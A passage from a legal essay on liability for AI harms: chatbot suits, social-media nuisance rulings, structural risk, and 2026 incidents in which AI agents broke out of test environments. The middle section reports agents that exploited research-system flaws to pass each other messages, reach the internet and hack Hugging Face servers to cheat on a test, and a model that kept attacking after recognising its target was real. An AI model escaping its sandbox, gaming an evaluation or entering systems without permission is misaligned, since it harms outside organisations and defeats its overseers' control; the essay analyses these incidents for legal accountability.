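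The states and the private plaintiffs rely on many of the same facts. Adam Raine's parents call ChatGPT's flattery and humanlike manner design defects, while the states cite the same features as evidence that OpenAI manipulated users to keep them engaged. The parents also combine the two approaches by adding a claim under California's unfair competition law to their design and warning claims.

Unlike defect law, consumer protection law could let a developer avoid some of these claims by promising less, without making its chatbot any safer. If OpenAI said openly that ChatGPT may encourage delusions, it would be harder to accuse the company of deception, but the man's brother would be in just as much danger.

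### What judges and settlements have left open

*Garcia* had already shown that a claim about a chatbot's design can survive an early attempt to dismiss it. Three rulings from 2026 dealt with more limited questions:

| Ruling | What the judge decided | What remained open |
|---|---|---|
| The California cases, 3 February | Twelve suits should proceed together, with no further challenges to the complaints until a coordinating judge took over | Whether ChatGPT is a product, and whether it is defective |
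| The suit for Soelberg's estate, 13 April | The federal case could continue alongside the state case | Whether ChatGPT contributed to the deaths |
| The stalking case, April | The account should stay blocked, and OpenAI had to hand over the chat logs | Whether OpenAI should have acted sooner |

The February order may have delayed an answer to the main legal question. Adam's parents and First County Bank had opposed coordination, while OpenAI supported it. By December the group had grown to 33 suits before Judge Ethan Schulman, and The San Francisco Focal still described whether a chatbot is a product or a service as a central issue.

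According to the Daily Journal, Judge Seeborg's reason in the federal case was that the state proceedings would not resolve every claim. That reason would hold equally well if ChatGPT had tried to talk Soelberg out of his delusions.

A ruling on whether a complaint states a valid claim would not settle whether the chatbot's design was unsafe or its users misused it. When a judge lets a design claim proceed, as in *Garcia*, the plaintiff's allegations have not yet been tested. A court could also dismiss every strict liability claim because ChatGPT is a service, without deciding whether the design was safe or the users had misused it.

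Settlements are harder still to interpret. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026), a legal guide, notes that a defendant with a winning legal argument may first have to disclose a great deal about its design decisions, internal tests and risk assessments. A company might settle because it expected to lose, or it might expect to win and settle anyway to avoid that disclosure or to keep a dead teenager's messages out of a public trial. When Character.AI and Google settled *Garcia*, no jury had decided whether the app was defective or whether it had caused Sewell Setzer's death.

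Settlements may also skew the precedents that remain. If companies pay to end the cases with the most damaging evidence, courts will decide the weaker ones, and later plaintiffs will have to work with those decisions. If companies instead settle the cheap cases and fight the expensive ones, the precedents could be skewed toward plaintiffs. Outsiders can't tell which is happening without knowing the settlement terms and seeing the evidence.

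## Who answers when an AI agent acts against instructions?

In the suits over ChatGPT, OpenAI can point to a user who started the conversation, but it has no user to blame when an AI agent breaks into another company's computers without being asked. In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed such break-ins, which happened while the companies were testing how well their models could hack. Nobody can sue an agent, so anyone who wants compensation has to show that someone who built, tested or ran it was at fault.

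### Break-ins that began as tests

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) is the company's own account of what its agents did during a test. Each agent had to break into some software and retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI meant the agents to work alone and without the internet. Its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, so some may have been impossible. Agents that got stuck exploited flaws in OpenAI's research systems to leave one another messages and to reach the internet, where they looked for ways to cheat.

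Their search led them to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Over several days they ran code on dozens of its servers and obtained login credentials and a limited amount of private data. This did not improve their scores. Most already had the right answer but wrongly concluded from the test's published description that it would not be enough. Some other agents came across the messages and refused to join in.

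After searching the records of 141,006 of its own test runs, Anthropic reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that three of its Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations. The tests used an environment supplied by Irregular, an outside firm that evaluates AI. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left that access open.

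In the most serious case, the fictional target shared its name with a real company's website, and a model accessed several hundred rows of that company's data. Another model uploaded malicious software to a public code library, and 15 real systems ran it within about an hour. A third model broke into a company's web application but stopped after identifying the target as real. Two of the organisations noticed nothing until Anthropic told them, and Anthropic was still trying to contact the third.

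Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, praised OpenAI's help with the investigation (Axios, 2026, *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*). But in September a public interest law group, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), sued OpenAI under California's computer crime and unfair competition laws (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI calls the suit meritless (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*).

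California's attorney general sued in November, alleging unfair competition and a public nuisance, which is roughly an unreasonable interference with the public's health, safety or comfort. Neither suit relies on product liability. The state alleges that OpenAI has lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing, and that some agents reached other organisations' employee records (Stanciuc, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*). OpenAI replies that the suit singles it out for a problem every major lab faces.

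The European Union may act too. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating both companies. By early December, the European Commission had asked them for information and was assessing their replies. Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026) reported that formal proceedings could open that month or in January, with fines of up to 3% of a company's yearly sales.

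But the EU's AI Act exempts research, and lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these break-ins, as Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. People familiar with the Commission's thinking say the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. If the exemption applies, the Act will have much the same gap as product liability, which does not cover models that developers only use internally.

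### What misalignment becomes in court

A simpler case shows what a claimant could argue if the agent were on sale. A delivery firm asks an AI agent when a shipment of insulin will leave a warehouse. One company supplies the agent's model, and a second sells the service that uses it. The agent's instructions forbid it to enter any system without permission. When the warehouse's website rejects its login, the agent breaks in and accidentally takes the stock system offline for a day. The warehouse loses $200,000 in sales, and a patient whose insulin does not arrive ends up in hospital.

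Shah and colleagues would probably call the break-in misalignment, because the agent had been given the rule. The outage looks more like a mistake, since nothing suggests that the agent expected it. The patient's lawyer would have to frame both as claims against a company.

The lawyer could call the break-in a malfunction, because the agent departed from its instructions. That argument has the same weakness as a manufacturing claim based on a behaviour specification, because any bad act departs from a rule against bad acts. In a design claim, the lawyer might propose an agent that has to ask a person before trying to get past a rejected login. In a negligence claim, the lawyer might allege that the developer's tests had shown the model breaking rules when it got stuck, and that the developer sold it without fixing the problem. A court could rule on any of these claims without deciding what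 the agent knew or wanted.

OpenAI describes its agents' actions as misaligned, while Anthropic considers its own incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had good reason to think their targets were simulated. But its oldest model continued after recognising that a target was real. Under Shah and colleagues' definitions, that run looks like misalignment, while other runs in the same review look like mistakes.

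Anthropic's diagnosis blames its models less, but it would give a claimant the easier case, because jurors can understand that somebody should have checked whether the internet was switched off. The word "misalignment" may suggest that the machine was at fault, but OpenAI's account also lists precautions that the company had not applied, and a lawyer would begin with those.

One of these was monitoring software that scans a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, which OpenAI had but did not run on these tests. OpenAI says its current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. OpenAI could defend the lack of other safeguards by arguing that they would have hidden the capabilities the test was meant to measure. That argument is weaker for monitoring, because a monitor can run during a test without making the model less capable.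 OpenAI might fairly reply that it improved the monitor after the break-in, and that the July version might have missed the signs.

An agent's state of mind could still matter under laws that require knowledge. California's computer crime law covers someone who "knowingly" gets into a computer without permission. During the Hugging Face attack, one agent wrote in its reasoning that the action was "arguably unauthorized". LASST alleges that the agents knew, but also that OpenAI's employees or officers caused the access with actual knowledge or in "willful blindness" (deliberately avoiding the truth).

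The allegation about employees and officers is more conventional. If a court instead treated the agent's reasoning as the company's knowledge, a developer could be liable for an agent that understood what it was doing but not for one that believed it was in a simulation. The court would also be treating the agent rather like an employee, which is the idea behind vicarious liability.

In California, a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system may not argue that the system caused the harm autonomously, according to a State Assembly analysis. CPM Legal (2026) identifies the rule as section 1714.46 of the state's Civil Code. The rule should stop a developer from treating its own agent as an independent wrongdoer, like the bombers in *Gaines-Tabb*. But on this wording, the patient must still prove that the developer was careless or the product defective, and the developer can still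 argue that nobody could have foreseen what happened.

### This break-in or any break-in?

Whether OpenAI could have foreseen the attack depends on how specifically a court describes it. Hardly anyone would have predicted that agents working on separate tasks would set up a message board, combine several unknown security flaws and attack Hugging Face to cheat on a test most of them had already solved. The general risk that an agent told to hack might hack the wrong thing is one many people would have predicted. OpenAI had that risk in mind, since it explains that its isolated environments limit whether a model's actions can affect the outside world.

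Judges have long disagreed about whether a general risk is enough to create a duty. In *Gaines-Tabb*, Judge Russell did not think the general possibility of a bombing was enough, but Judge Conway found a duty in *Garcia* based on a general risk from releasing the app.

OpenAI had also received more specific warnings. In late May an internal team saw an agent using the message board and noticed some forbidden internet access. In early July the agents' activity crashed the service that hosted the board. The security team repaired and rebuilt it, which wiped the messages, and testing resumed. The leaders who handled the crash did not know about the board or understand how significant it was. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, it should have responded sooner to some of the early signals.

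In a negligence case, OpenAI would gain little from showing that its leaders did not know. If a reasonable company would have passed the warning from one team to another, failing to do so may be the breach. *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) alleges that OpenAI "knowingly" tested advanced models without adequate safeguards. But a company can knowingly leave out a safeguard without knowing that a break-in will follow, so this allegation may amount to recklessness rather than intent.

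The two sides also seem to disagree about when OpenAI learned of the attack. Stanciuc, citing the state's complaint, reports that OpenAI learned of it only when Hugging Face told it. OpenAI said in August that its own security alert went off on 19 July, and that it traced the activity to the Hugging Face break-in the next day and then notified the company. In both accounts, OpenAI found out days after the break-in. The timing bears more on whether OpenAI was watching its agents closely enough than on whether the attack was foreseeable.

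Developers will find it harder to call the next such attack unforeseeable. Every major developer has been able to read about the Hugging Face attack since 21 July, and the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026) sent OpenAI a letter about it on behalf of several states two weeks later. A court might excuse the developer of the first agent that broke into an outside system in a surprising way, but it should be less willing to excuse developers for later, similar attacks.

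#### Abungu's broad categories

In *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, Abungu (2026) proposes that courts settle part of this question in advance. Foreseeability can matter to duty, breach and causation in American negligence law, but the proposal mainly concerns duty, in states where duty still depends heavily on foreseeability. Judges there would accept as a general rule that autonomous agents may injure people through "misalignment, malfunction, or misuse".

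In the insulin case, the patient would not have to show that anyone could have predicted the rejected login or the outage. Abungu's list is close to the categories that safety researchers use, but under his approach the developer would owe the patient a duty whichever category applied.

He argues that agents are unpredictable partly because of what he calls "abstraction choices". Developers often choose a model that performs well over one that people can interpret, and they deliberately give up direct control so that agents can work unsupervised. He thinks it would be unfair to let developers use the resulting unpredictable behavior as an excuse.

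The companies behind the insulin agent could have made it ask a person what to do when the login failed. If the complaint is about interpretability, a developer could reasonably answer that nobody knows how to build an equally capable agent whose actions people can fully predict. But that answer does little to justify leaving out a control like this one.

The main objection to broad categories is that liability would spread too far, because almost any injury involving an agent fits one of them. Abungu responds by keeping the detailed questions about breach and causation. If the patient's sister rushed to the hospital, parked badly and tripped over the kerb on her way back to the car, the developer might owe her a duty under his rule. She would probably still lose, because her injury has so little to do with the break-in.

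This answer limits who wins more than who can sue. Judges usually decide whether there was a duty, sometimes before the defendant has to hand over any documents. Breach and causation usually go to a jury, so a careful developer would spend more time and money on cases it eventually won. Abungu could reply that injured people cannot find out whether a developer was careful if judges dismiss their claims before the developer has to disclose any evidence.

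Claimants may also gain less than they hope, because a developer that loses the argument about foreseeability at the duty stage can repeat it when the court considers causation. Gabriel Weil, whose work Abungu discusses, would have courts take a broad view of foreseeability at that stage too, so that a developer could be liable if the general risk was foreseeable, even if the specific harm was not. That would help claimants more, but it would weaken the limit that Abungu relies on to stop liability from spreading.

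Abungu limits his proposal to personal injury. The proposal would help the patient but not the warehouse, which lost only money. It would not help Hugging Face either, unless someone there was injured.

### When a person would have committed a crime

Even if the developer owed the warehouse a duty, the warehouse would have to prove carelessness, and the companies that built and ran the agent hold most of the evidence. Ramakrishnan proposes a behavioural malfunction rule to address this problem. If a model behaves much like a person committing a crime or an intentional tort, or clearly falls short of legitimate expectations of safe performance, the claimant could take the case to a jury without further evidence of a breach.

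He models the rule on product liability's malfunction doctrine. His version belongs to negligence, so it would not require a sale and could apply to a model that its developer only used internally. The warehouse would show that the agent broke into its computers, which would probably be a crime if a person did it. The judge would then let the jury decide whether the developer had been careless. The rule is not strict liability, because the developer could still win by showing that it had tested the model thoroughly and restricted what the model could do.

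The comparison with crime is complicated because many crimes require a guilty mind. A human security tester would probably not commit a crime if her employer had wrongly told her that the network she was attacking was a simulation. Anthropic's models were in a similar position for most of their runs. If courts compared only outward behaviour, all three break-ins would qualify. If they also considered what the model had recognised, the strongest claim would belong to the company attacked by the model that carried on after realising its target was real.

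The second approach would bring something like Shah and colleagues' distinction between misalignment and mistakes into negligence law. If a model appeared to know that it was breaking into a stranger's database, that would be evidence that something went wrong in the developer's training or supervision of it. But the outcome would then depend on how experts interpret the model's written reasoning. Courts might avoid this by relying on legitimate expectations instead. A company can reasonably expect that another company's test will not break into its database, whatever the model believes.

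The patient who took the wrong drug dose would gain less from the rule. Giving honest but wrong medical advice is not much like a crime, so she would have to show that the chatbot clearly fell short of legitimate expectations. She would then face much the same argument about what people expect of chatbots as in product liability. The rule would therefore probably help victims of misalignment more than victims of mistakes.

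Ramakrishnan would also let claimants recover for economic or emotional harm when a model's behaviour closely resembles serious human wrongdoing. This would help the warehouse and perhaps Hugging Face. But if the agent had taken the stock system offline through an innocent error, without breaking in, Abungu's proposal would not cover the warehouse's financial loss, and Ramakrishnan's probably would not either.

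Such rules could make developers less willing to look for problems. Ramakrishnan warns that the threat of liability discourages them from investigating and disclosing new risks. Anthropic chose to review its 141,006 runs, and two of the victims learned of the break-ins only because it did. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, California's new law on advanced AI did not require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face attack.

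The malfunction rule could give developers less reason to keep poor records but more reason to hide a break-in. A claimant who knew about the break-in would need fewer of the developer's internal documents, and the fact that it happened would be enough to reach a jury. This is one reason Ramakrishnan wants a regulator or neutral experts to check that developers investigate these risks properly.

### Developer, deployer and user

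Responsibility is easiest to assign when one company builds and runs the agent. LASST's complaint describes OpenAI as "both the developer and deployer" of the agents that attacked Hugging Face, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). OpenAI has disclosed that its models also reached the internet during other tests run by Irregular and by the UK government's AI Security Institute, and in each case two organisations had some control over what happened.

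| Tests | Who supplied or ran the test environment? | Should the models have had internet access? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's models, Hugging Face attack | OpenAI | No, but the agents exploited flaws to get it |
| Anthropic's models, three break-ins | Irregular, with instructions from Anthropic | No, but a misunderstanding left it open |
| OpenAI's models, tested by Irregular | Irregular | No |
| OpenAI's models, tested by the AI Security Institute | The AI Security Institute | Yes, so that the test would be realistic |

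If agents had harmed someone during the institute's test, the institute would have had to justify its decision to allow internet access. OpenAI might still share the blame if it had known that the model tended to attack outsiders and had not told the institute. In Anthropic's case, either company could have checked the connection. Anthropic writes that it is approaching the fixes as if it alone were responsible, but it presents this as good engineering practice, not as a view on how a court should divide damages.

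A claimant may not know which company made the crucial error, and the behavioural malfunction rule does not solve this. The English judges in the flour-barrel case could infer carelessness because one business controlled the barrel. An agent's break-in suggests that somebody was careless, but it does not show whether it was the company that trained the model or the one that connected it to the internet.

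The insulin case has three possible defendants: the developer that trained the model, the software company that built it into a service, and the delivery firm that gave it the task. Section 1714.46 covers anyone who developed, modified or used the AI, so none of them could blame the agent's autonomy in a California court, though the section would not obviously prevent them from blaming one another.

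The software company may have had more influence over the agent's behaviour than its role suggests. OpenAI later repeated its hacking test with ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software, and found that the model's tendency to attack the infrastructure could fall by a factor of more than 100. A deployer often chooses the instructions and surrounding software. If the software company had replaced the developer's tested version with a cheaper one of its own, a jury could reasonably assign the company most of the blame.

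But the software company could only weigh that risk if it knew about it. Suppose the developer had measured the same hundredfold difference and told nobody. The software company might have assumed that the model was safe with any reasonable instructions, and the developer's silence would then be the more serious failure. The patient could sue the developer for negligence, or claim a warning defect if the court accepted that the model was a product.

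The delivery firm is probably the least responsible, because it asked an ordinary question and had no reason to expect a break-in. OpenAI found that its agents took increasingly risky steps when a task seemed impossible, but a customer usually can't tell which tasks an agent will find impossible. The firm would be more responsible if it had ignored an alert that the agent was trying to get around a rejected login, or if it had told the agent to get the information by any means necessary. In the second case, the software company would also have to explain why a customer's instruction could override the rule against entering other people's systems.

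## Can anyone be liable for a structural risk?

The patient and the warehouse in the insulin case could at least identify the companies that built and used the agent. Structural risks are harder to take to court because they arise from circumstances that many companies or countries share. Zwetsloot and Dafoe distinguish how competition and other pressures affect people's decisions about AI from how AI changes the pressures everyone faces. A court can often hold a company liable for carelessness that competition encouraged, but it has much less basis for liability when AI systems do what their makers intended and society is worse off as a result.

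### A brake that engineers switched off

On 18 March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she wheeled a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's engineers had switched off the car's emergency brake under competitive pressure. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* used the crash as an example of an accident that also had structural causes. A commenter objected that the engineers had chosen looking good over safety. The author agreed that the crash was not simply an accident and pointed to the bad incentives.

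A negligence claim could use both descriptions. The pressure explains why the engineers took the risk, and their decision to take it is the alleged breach. If a working brake would have prevented the crash, causation would have been fairly easy to prove. A product claim would have been harder, because Uber was testing the car and had not sold it.

No court ruled on any of this. Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks, on undisclosed terms. A year later, an Arizona prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against the company. Prosecutors did charge the test driver, Rafaela Vasquez, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. The criminal case therefore held only the last person in the causal chain responsible, a habit that Zwetsloot and Dafoe criticise. The civil claim was against the company, but the settlement left open how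 far competitive pressure might have excused its conduct.

An AI developer probably could not use other developers' cuts in testing as a complete defence. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites a 1932 decision that a tugboat owner breached its duty of care by not having a working radio receiver aboard, although going without one was common practice. A receiver was cheap compared with the cargo lost for want of one.

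### When the AI works as intended

A freelance translator who loses her work when hospitals and publishers start using AI would have to show that the software was defective to bring a product claim, but her clients left because it translates well.

She would also need an injury that product liability covers, and she has lost only money. Courts have long refused to compensate people for losing customers to fair competition. In 1410, English judges rejected a claim by two Gloucester schoolmasters whose rival had attracted their pupils and forced them to lower their fees.

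Even if a court overlooked both problems, she would have to choose a defendant. Several developers sell translation models, and dozens of clients decided to use them. If she sued one developer and proved that it should never have released its model, the developer could answer that her clients would have bought a competitor's model instead.

Other structural harms run into some of these obstacles but not all of them:

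| Harm | Is a product defective? | Is there a physical injury? | Could one defendant have prevented it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A translator loses her work | No, the software translates well | No | Probably not, if other developers sell similar software |
| AI that can find hidden submarines makes a nuclear war more likely | No, it finds them as intended | Only if the war happens | Probably not, if several countries have similar systems |
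| A patient ignores a genuine phone call from his hospital because he has had so many calls with faked voices | Perhaps, if the voice software lacked basic safeguards | Yes | No, if any one company's software made only a few of the fakes |

The patient who ignored the call has the best claim of the three. The hospital had called to tell him to stop taking a contaminated medicine, and he became seriously ill because he didn't believe it. He can prove a physical injury and perhaps a defect. But no AI took part in the hospital's call, and the fakes that made him distrust his phone came from many companies' software, so he can't show which company made the difference. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* describes cases like this as "non-AI" risks that AI partly causes.

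### Would the harm have happened anyway?

To prove causation, a claimant normally has to show that the injury would not have happened but for the defendant's wrongful act. Only some structural harms fail this test, although structural risk seems to fail it by definition, since changing one actor's behaviour would leave the danger roughly the same.

Suppose five developers of medical chatbots each plan six months of safety testing. Each hears that the others may release early, so all five cut testing to one month. Their chatbots share a flaw that a second month would have revealed. Each developer has a fifth of the market, and each chatbot injures 200 people a year, for a total of 1,000. If only one developer had kept to its plan, its customers would have gone to the other four, and the total would still have been about 1,000. This is a structural risk in Zwetsloot and Dafoe's sense, because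 their concern is the overall level of risk.

A court deals with one injury at a time. A woman injured by the first developer's chatbot would say that proper testing would have prevented her injury. The developer might reply that she would then have used a rival's chatbot and received the same bad advice. Courts do not usually accept this excuse from the party that did the harm. A driver who runs over a pedestrian can't escape liability by showing that the next car would have hit her. All 1,000 people could therefore bring ordinary claims, even though no developer could have reduced the total by slowing down alone.

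The man who ignored the hospital's call is in a different position, because he suffered one injury to which all the voice companies contributed. Here the researcher and the court ask nearly the same question, whether better behavior by any one company would have prevented the injury. It would not have, because he would have received only slightly fewer fake calls and would still have hung up. His claim against each company therefore fails.

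The argument that claims for structural harms fail on causation therefore applies to a harm that many actors produce together, not to many separate injuries that each came from one company's product. Competition among developers can cause both kinds of harm. For example, the five chatbots might injure 1,000 identifiable patients and also make people so distrustful of medical advice that fewer vaccinate their children. The patients can sue, but a child who catches measles as a result probably can't.

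### Fires, cliffs and pills

Courts sometimes relax the but-for test when it would let every wrongdoer escape liability. The textbook example is two carelessly started fires that merge and burn down a house. Either fire alone would have destroyed it, so neither was necessary, but American courts generally treat both as causes.

The American Law Institute's third Restatement extends the idea to a case that looks more like structural risk. Three people carelessly lean on a car parked at the edge of a cliff, and it rolls off. Any two of them would have been enough to move it, so it would have fallen even if one had stayed away, but each still counts as a cause. Similarly, if five companies carelessly sold voice software without safeguards, and the output of any four would have destroyed the man's trust in his phone, he could argue that each of the five was a cause.

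The Restatement excludes trivial contributions, so his argument would still weaken as the number of companies grows from five to 500. He must also show that each company did something wrong, because the exception relaxes only the rule on causation. That may be possible if they all ignored a cheap safeguard, but the translator could not show it, because selling good translation software is not careless.

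Market-share liability addresses a different problem, where the claimant cannot tell who injured her. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), Judith Sindell alleged that her tumour was caused by DES, a drug her mother had taken during pregnancy to prevent miscarriage. About 200 companies had made DES, often to an identical formula, and she could not find out whose pills her mother had taken. The California Supreme Court let her sue the makers of a substantial share of the DES on the relevant market. Each would pay a percentage of the damages equal to its market share unless it proved that it could not have made the pills.

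Market-share liability could help the victim of a criminal who ran a downloaded AI model in private and left no record of which model it was. But AI models differ far more than pills made to one formula. Suppose two developers each have half the market, and one developer's model enables a successful attack in one attempt out of 100, while the other's does so in one out of 1,000. If attackers try both equally often, the first model accounts for ten of every 11 successful attacks, yet the two developers would pay equal damages. A court could adjust the shares for risk, but it would need reliable tests of both models. Many states have also rejected *Sindell* or confined it to DES.

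Market-share liability would do little for the man who ignored the call, even if every state adopted it. One manufacturer's pills injured Sindell, and the only unknown was which manufacturer made them. The man's injury came from the combined effect of many products, so better records would not identify a single product responsible for it.

### Pollution from a social media platform

A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with a right that the public shares, such as the right to reasonably clean air. A government can usually sue over a public nuisance that harms a whole community without proving each resident's injury. In August 2026, Judge Bryan Biedscheid of New Mexico's First Judicial District Court applied public nuisance law to Instagram and Facebook in *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree*.

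Meta had compared itself to a polluting factory to argue that a court may make a factory stop its emissions but not close it. Biedscheid accepted the comparison and used it against the company, treating the platforms as the factory and the psychological harm to children and their sexual exploitation as the pollution. He reasoned that the harm was public because it spread to schools, hospitals and the police.

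His reasoning on causation is the most useful part for AI. Zachary Ward, an expert witness, estimated that 21% of New Mexico children aged 11 to 17 with a mental health concern would not have had one but for social media. This is but-for evidence about the whole industry rather than Meta alone. In a 2024 survey, 73% of American teenagers used YouTube every day and 57% used TikTok, compared with 50% for Meta's Instagram. If Instagram had disappeared, many of its teenage users would presumably have spent the time on another app.

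Biedscheid did not need to work out what they would have done, because under New Mexico's standard jury instruction, an act is a cause if it contributed to the harm as a "significant link". The but-for clause is in brackets, like other wording that judges adapt to the case. He found that Meta was a cause of the crisis and had contributed substantially to it, which is a weaker finding than that the crisis would not exist without Meta. Experts had described Meta's platforms as a substantial factor, and school staff had complained about Instagram more than other apps. He also relied on a California case about lead paint, in which several manufacturers were liable although others had added to the problem.

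This comes closer than any of the other exceptions to making a company answer for a structural harm. It is also one trial judge's ruling, and the details show how much the theory still demands. New Mexico had to prove that the harm already existed or was highly probable. It had to identify a right that the public shares, since many private injuries do not necessarily add up to a public one. (The judgment cites an example in which pollution deprives 100 landowners of water for their land, which is not enough, and one in which it kills the fish in a river where everyone may fish, which is.)

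Biedscheid ordered Meta to pay $567 million into a fund, most of it for treatment. He rejected a 15-year plan because it would have paid for harms that did not yet exist. He also refused to make Meta redesign its recommendation algorithms, according to PPC Land.

Courts in other states disagree about whether nuisance law should cover products. In 2021 Oklahoma's highest court overturned a $465 million judgment against Johnson & Johnson over opioid painkillers, ruling that nuisance law did not cover making and selling a lawful product. Ohio's highest court decided in 2024 that the state's product liability act had abolished nuisance claims over the sale of products. But in 2025 a federal appeals court held, in an opioid distributor case that Biedscheid cites, that West Virginia law lets a court order defendants to pay for repairing the harm.

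Under the Ohio decision, an AI developer's defense against a defect claim could help the state bring a nuisance claim. Ohio's act covers only tangible products, so a developer might defeat a defect claim by arguing that its model is not a product. The state could then reply that, for the same reason, the act does not abolish its nuisance claim.

Climate change is the closest comparison for a harm with millions of contributors. Kivalina, an Alaskan village losing its land to the sea, sued about two dozen energy companies in 2008. A federal judge dismissed the case the following year, partly because nobody could trace the erosion to any particular company's emissions. An appeals court upheld the dismissal for a different reason, that federal law on air pollution had displaced the claim. In 2023, however, Hawaii's highest court let Honolulu continue a suit against oil companies. The court treated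 it as a deceptive marketing case, and each company is responsible for its own deception even though the companies cause warming together.

### From a social crisis to a list of features

Lawyers suing social media companies similarly focused on design decisions. A decline in teenagers' mental health has many causes and no obvious defendant, but a particular company chose to use endless scrolling, night-time notifications and public counts of "likes", and its internal documents may show what it knew about them. New Mexico also had another reason to focus on design. Federal law protects platforms from liability for what their users post, so the state deliberately avoided suing Meta as a publisher, according to a presentation by the New Mexico Department of Justice.

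The method produced a series of results in 2026:

| Result | Legal theory | What the case counted or measured | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles jury, March | Negligence, including a failure to warn | One woman's depression and anxiety | $6 million from Meta and YouTube |
| New Mexico jury, March | Unfair practices | Under-18s who used the platforms without proper information about the risks | $375 million from Meta |
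| New Mexico judge, August | Public nuisance | A statewide mental health crisis | $567 million from Meta |
| Settlement with most states, August | Mainly consumer protection and children's privacy | Nothing, because Meta settled during the trial | Up to $17.1 billion from Meta |
| New Mexico judge, October | Unfair practices | Misleading statements about Facebook | $25 billion from Meta |

None of these results was a finding of strict liability for a defective product. The facts concerned product design, but the legal grounds were negligence, nuisance and consumer protection law.

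The Los Angeles case shows how the method turns a structural harm back into an individual one. The plaintiff was a woman who had used social media compulsively as a small child. Huamani and Ortutay (2026) report that jurors deliberated for more than 40 hours before finding Meta and YouTube negligent in the design or operation of their platforms. The jurors assigned 70% of the responsibility to Meta and 30% to YouTube, according to Good Morning America. They would find it much harder to divide blame for a national trend among every platform, school and family that contributed to it than between two companies that one person used.

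Consumer protection law avoids most of the causation problem, and so do the states' suits against OpenAI. The New Mexico jury had to decide how many young people used Meta's platforms but would have stayed away if they had been properly told of the risks. The jury still had to consider what would have happened otherwise, but about the decision to use the platforms rather than the illness.

The October case went further. Hendricks (2026), in *'No corporation is too powerful'*, reports that a jury found 43,899,720 violations in Meta's statements to Facebook users about subjects such as privacy, misinformation and hate speech. At up to $5,000 per violation, the penalty came to about $219 billion before the judge reduced it to $25 billion, or roughly $570 per violation. Misinformation is a standard example of how technology might erode public trust, but the state had to prove only that Meta had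 misled people, not how much trust Facebook had destroyed.

The August settlement is the only one of these results designed to change the competition. *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) sets out the terms, which needed court approval. Meta agreed to limit users under 18 to two hours a day by default, and to block their access between midnight and 6 a.m. unless a parent lifts the restriction. If other platforms accept similar terms, the daily limit falls to one hour and the block runs from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m.

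OPB's *Why Meta's settlement could be an 'inflection point'* (2026) reports that Meta will pay $12 billion over ten years, and another $5 billion only if YouTube, TikTok and Snap also settle, pay similar penalties and make similar changes. Texas reached a separate deal worth more than $1 billion, according to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026), which is why some accounts put the total at $18 billion.

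Meta (2026), a defendant, made the structural argument in its announcement when it said that it wanted teenagers to benefit but "we cannot do it alone". Platformer described Meta as presenting a prisoner's dilemma as moral leadership. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by refusing to cooperate, although all of them would be better off if everyone cooperated. The conditional terms are a sensible response to this problem, because the strictest limits would apply only once Meta's competitors can't profit from them, although Meta's motives may well be selfish, since it would like its rivals to face the same restrictions.

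### How much of this would work for AI?

These claims extend most easily to chatbots that keep people talking. Bernard and Hendrix find that the eight states' suits against OpenAI resemble the claims against Meta. The states also cite harm to critical thinking, which no individual plaintiff could easily prove. The law that protects platforms may help OpenAI less than it helped Meta, because ChatGPT writes its own answers rather than just displaying other users' posts. OpenAI could still argue that those answers are protected speech.

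Dangerous medical advice might qualify as a public nuisance. Biedscheid relied on a 1940 decision that an unskilled person who practised medicine day after day could be a nuisance because this put the whole community's health at risk. A state could compare that person to a chatbot that regularly recommends dangerous doses. The state would need evidence of harm beyond a series of injured patients, such as hospitals unable to cope with the number of poisonings.

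Rushed testing is a harder case. The states accuse OpenAI of hurrying from one release to the next without enough safety testing, which is very close to what safety researchers mean by a race. They present this as evidence that OpenAI's safety claims were false, so they don't have to prove what would have happened if OpenAI had slowed down. But a developer could avoid this kind of legal claim by promising less.

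The method does not work for the translator or for nuclear deterrence. Meta could remove a "like" count and still run a social network, but a translation model without its harmful feature would no longer translate. New Mexico's courts also will not issue an injunction to prevent a "doubtful, eventual, or contingent" danger, and a war that might follow from better submarine detection is that kind of danger.

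The settlement may be a better model than the verdicts for dealing with harm from competition among developers. A state that had sued one AI developer could accept three months of testing before each release, rising to six once the developer's main rivals agreed to the same. No company would then have to give up its lead by being careful first. The deal would not bind developers abroad or anyone else the state could not sue. The state would also need a strong case to get the first developer to sign. Meta settled eight days into a trial over harm that the states said had already happened, and a developer whose hasty testing had not yet hurt anyone would have much less reason to settle.

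## Would a different liability rule cover what defect law misses?

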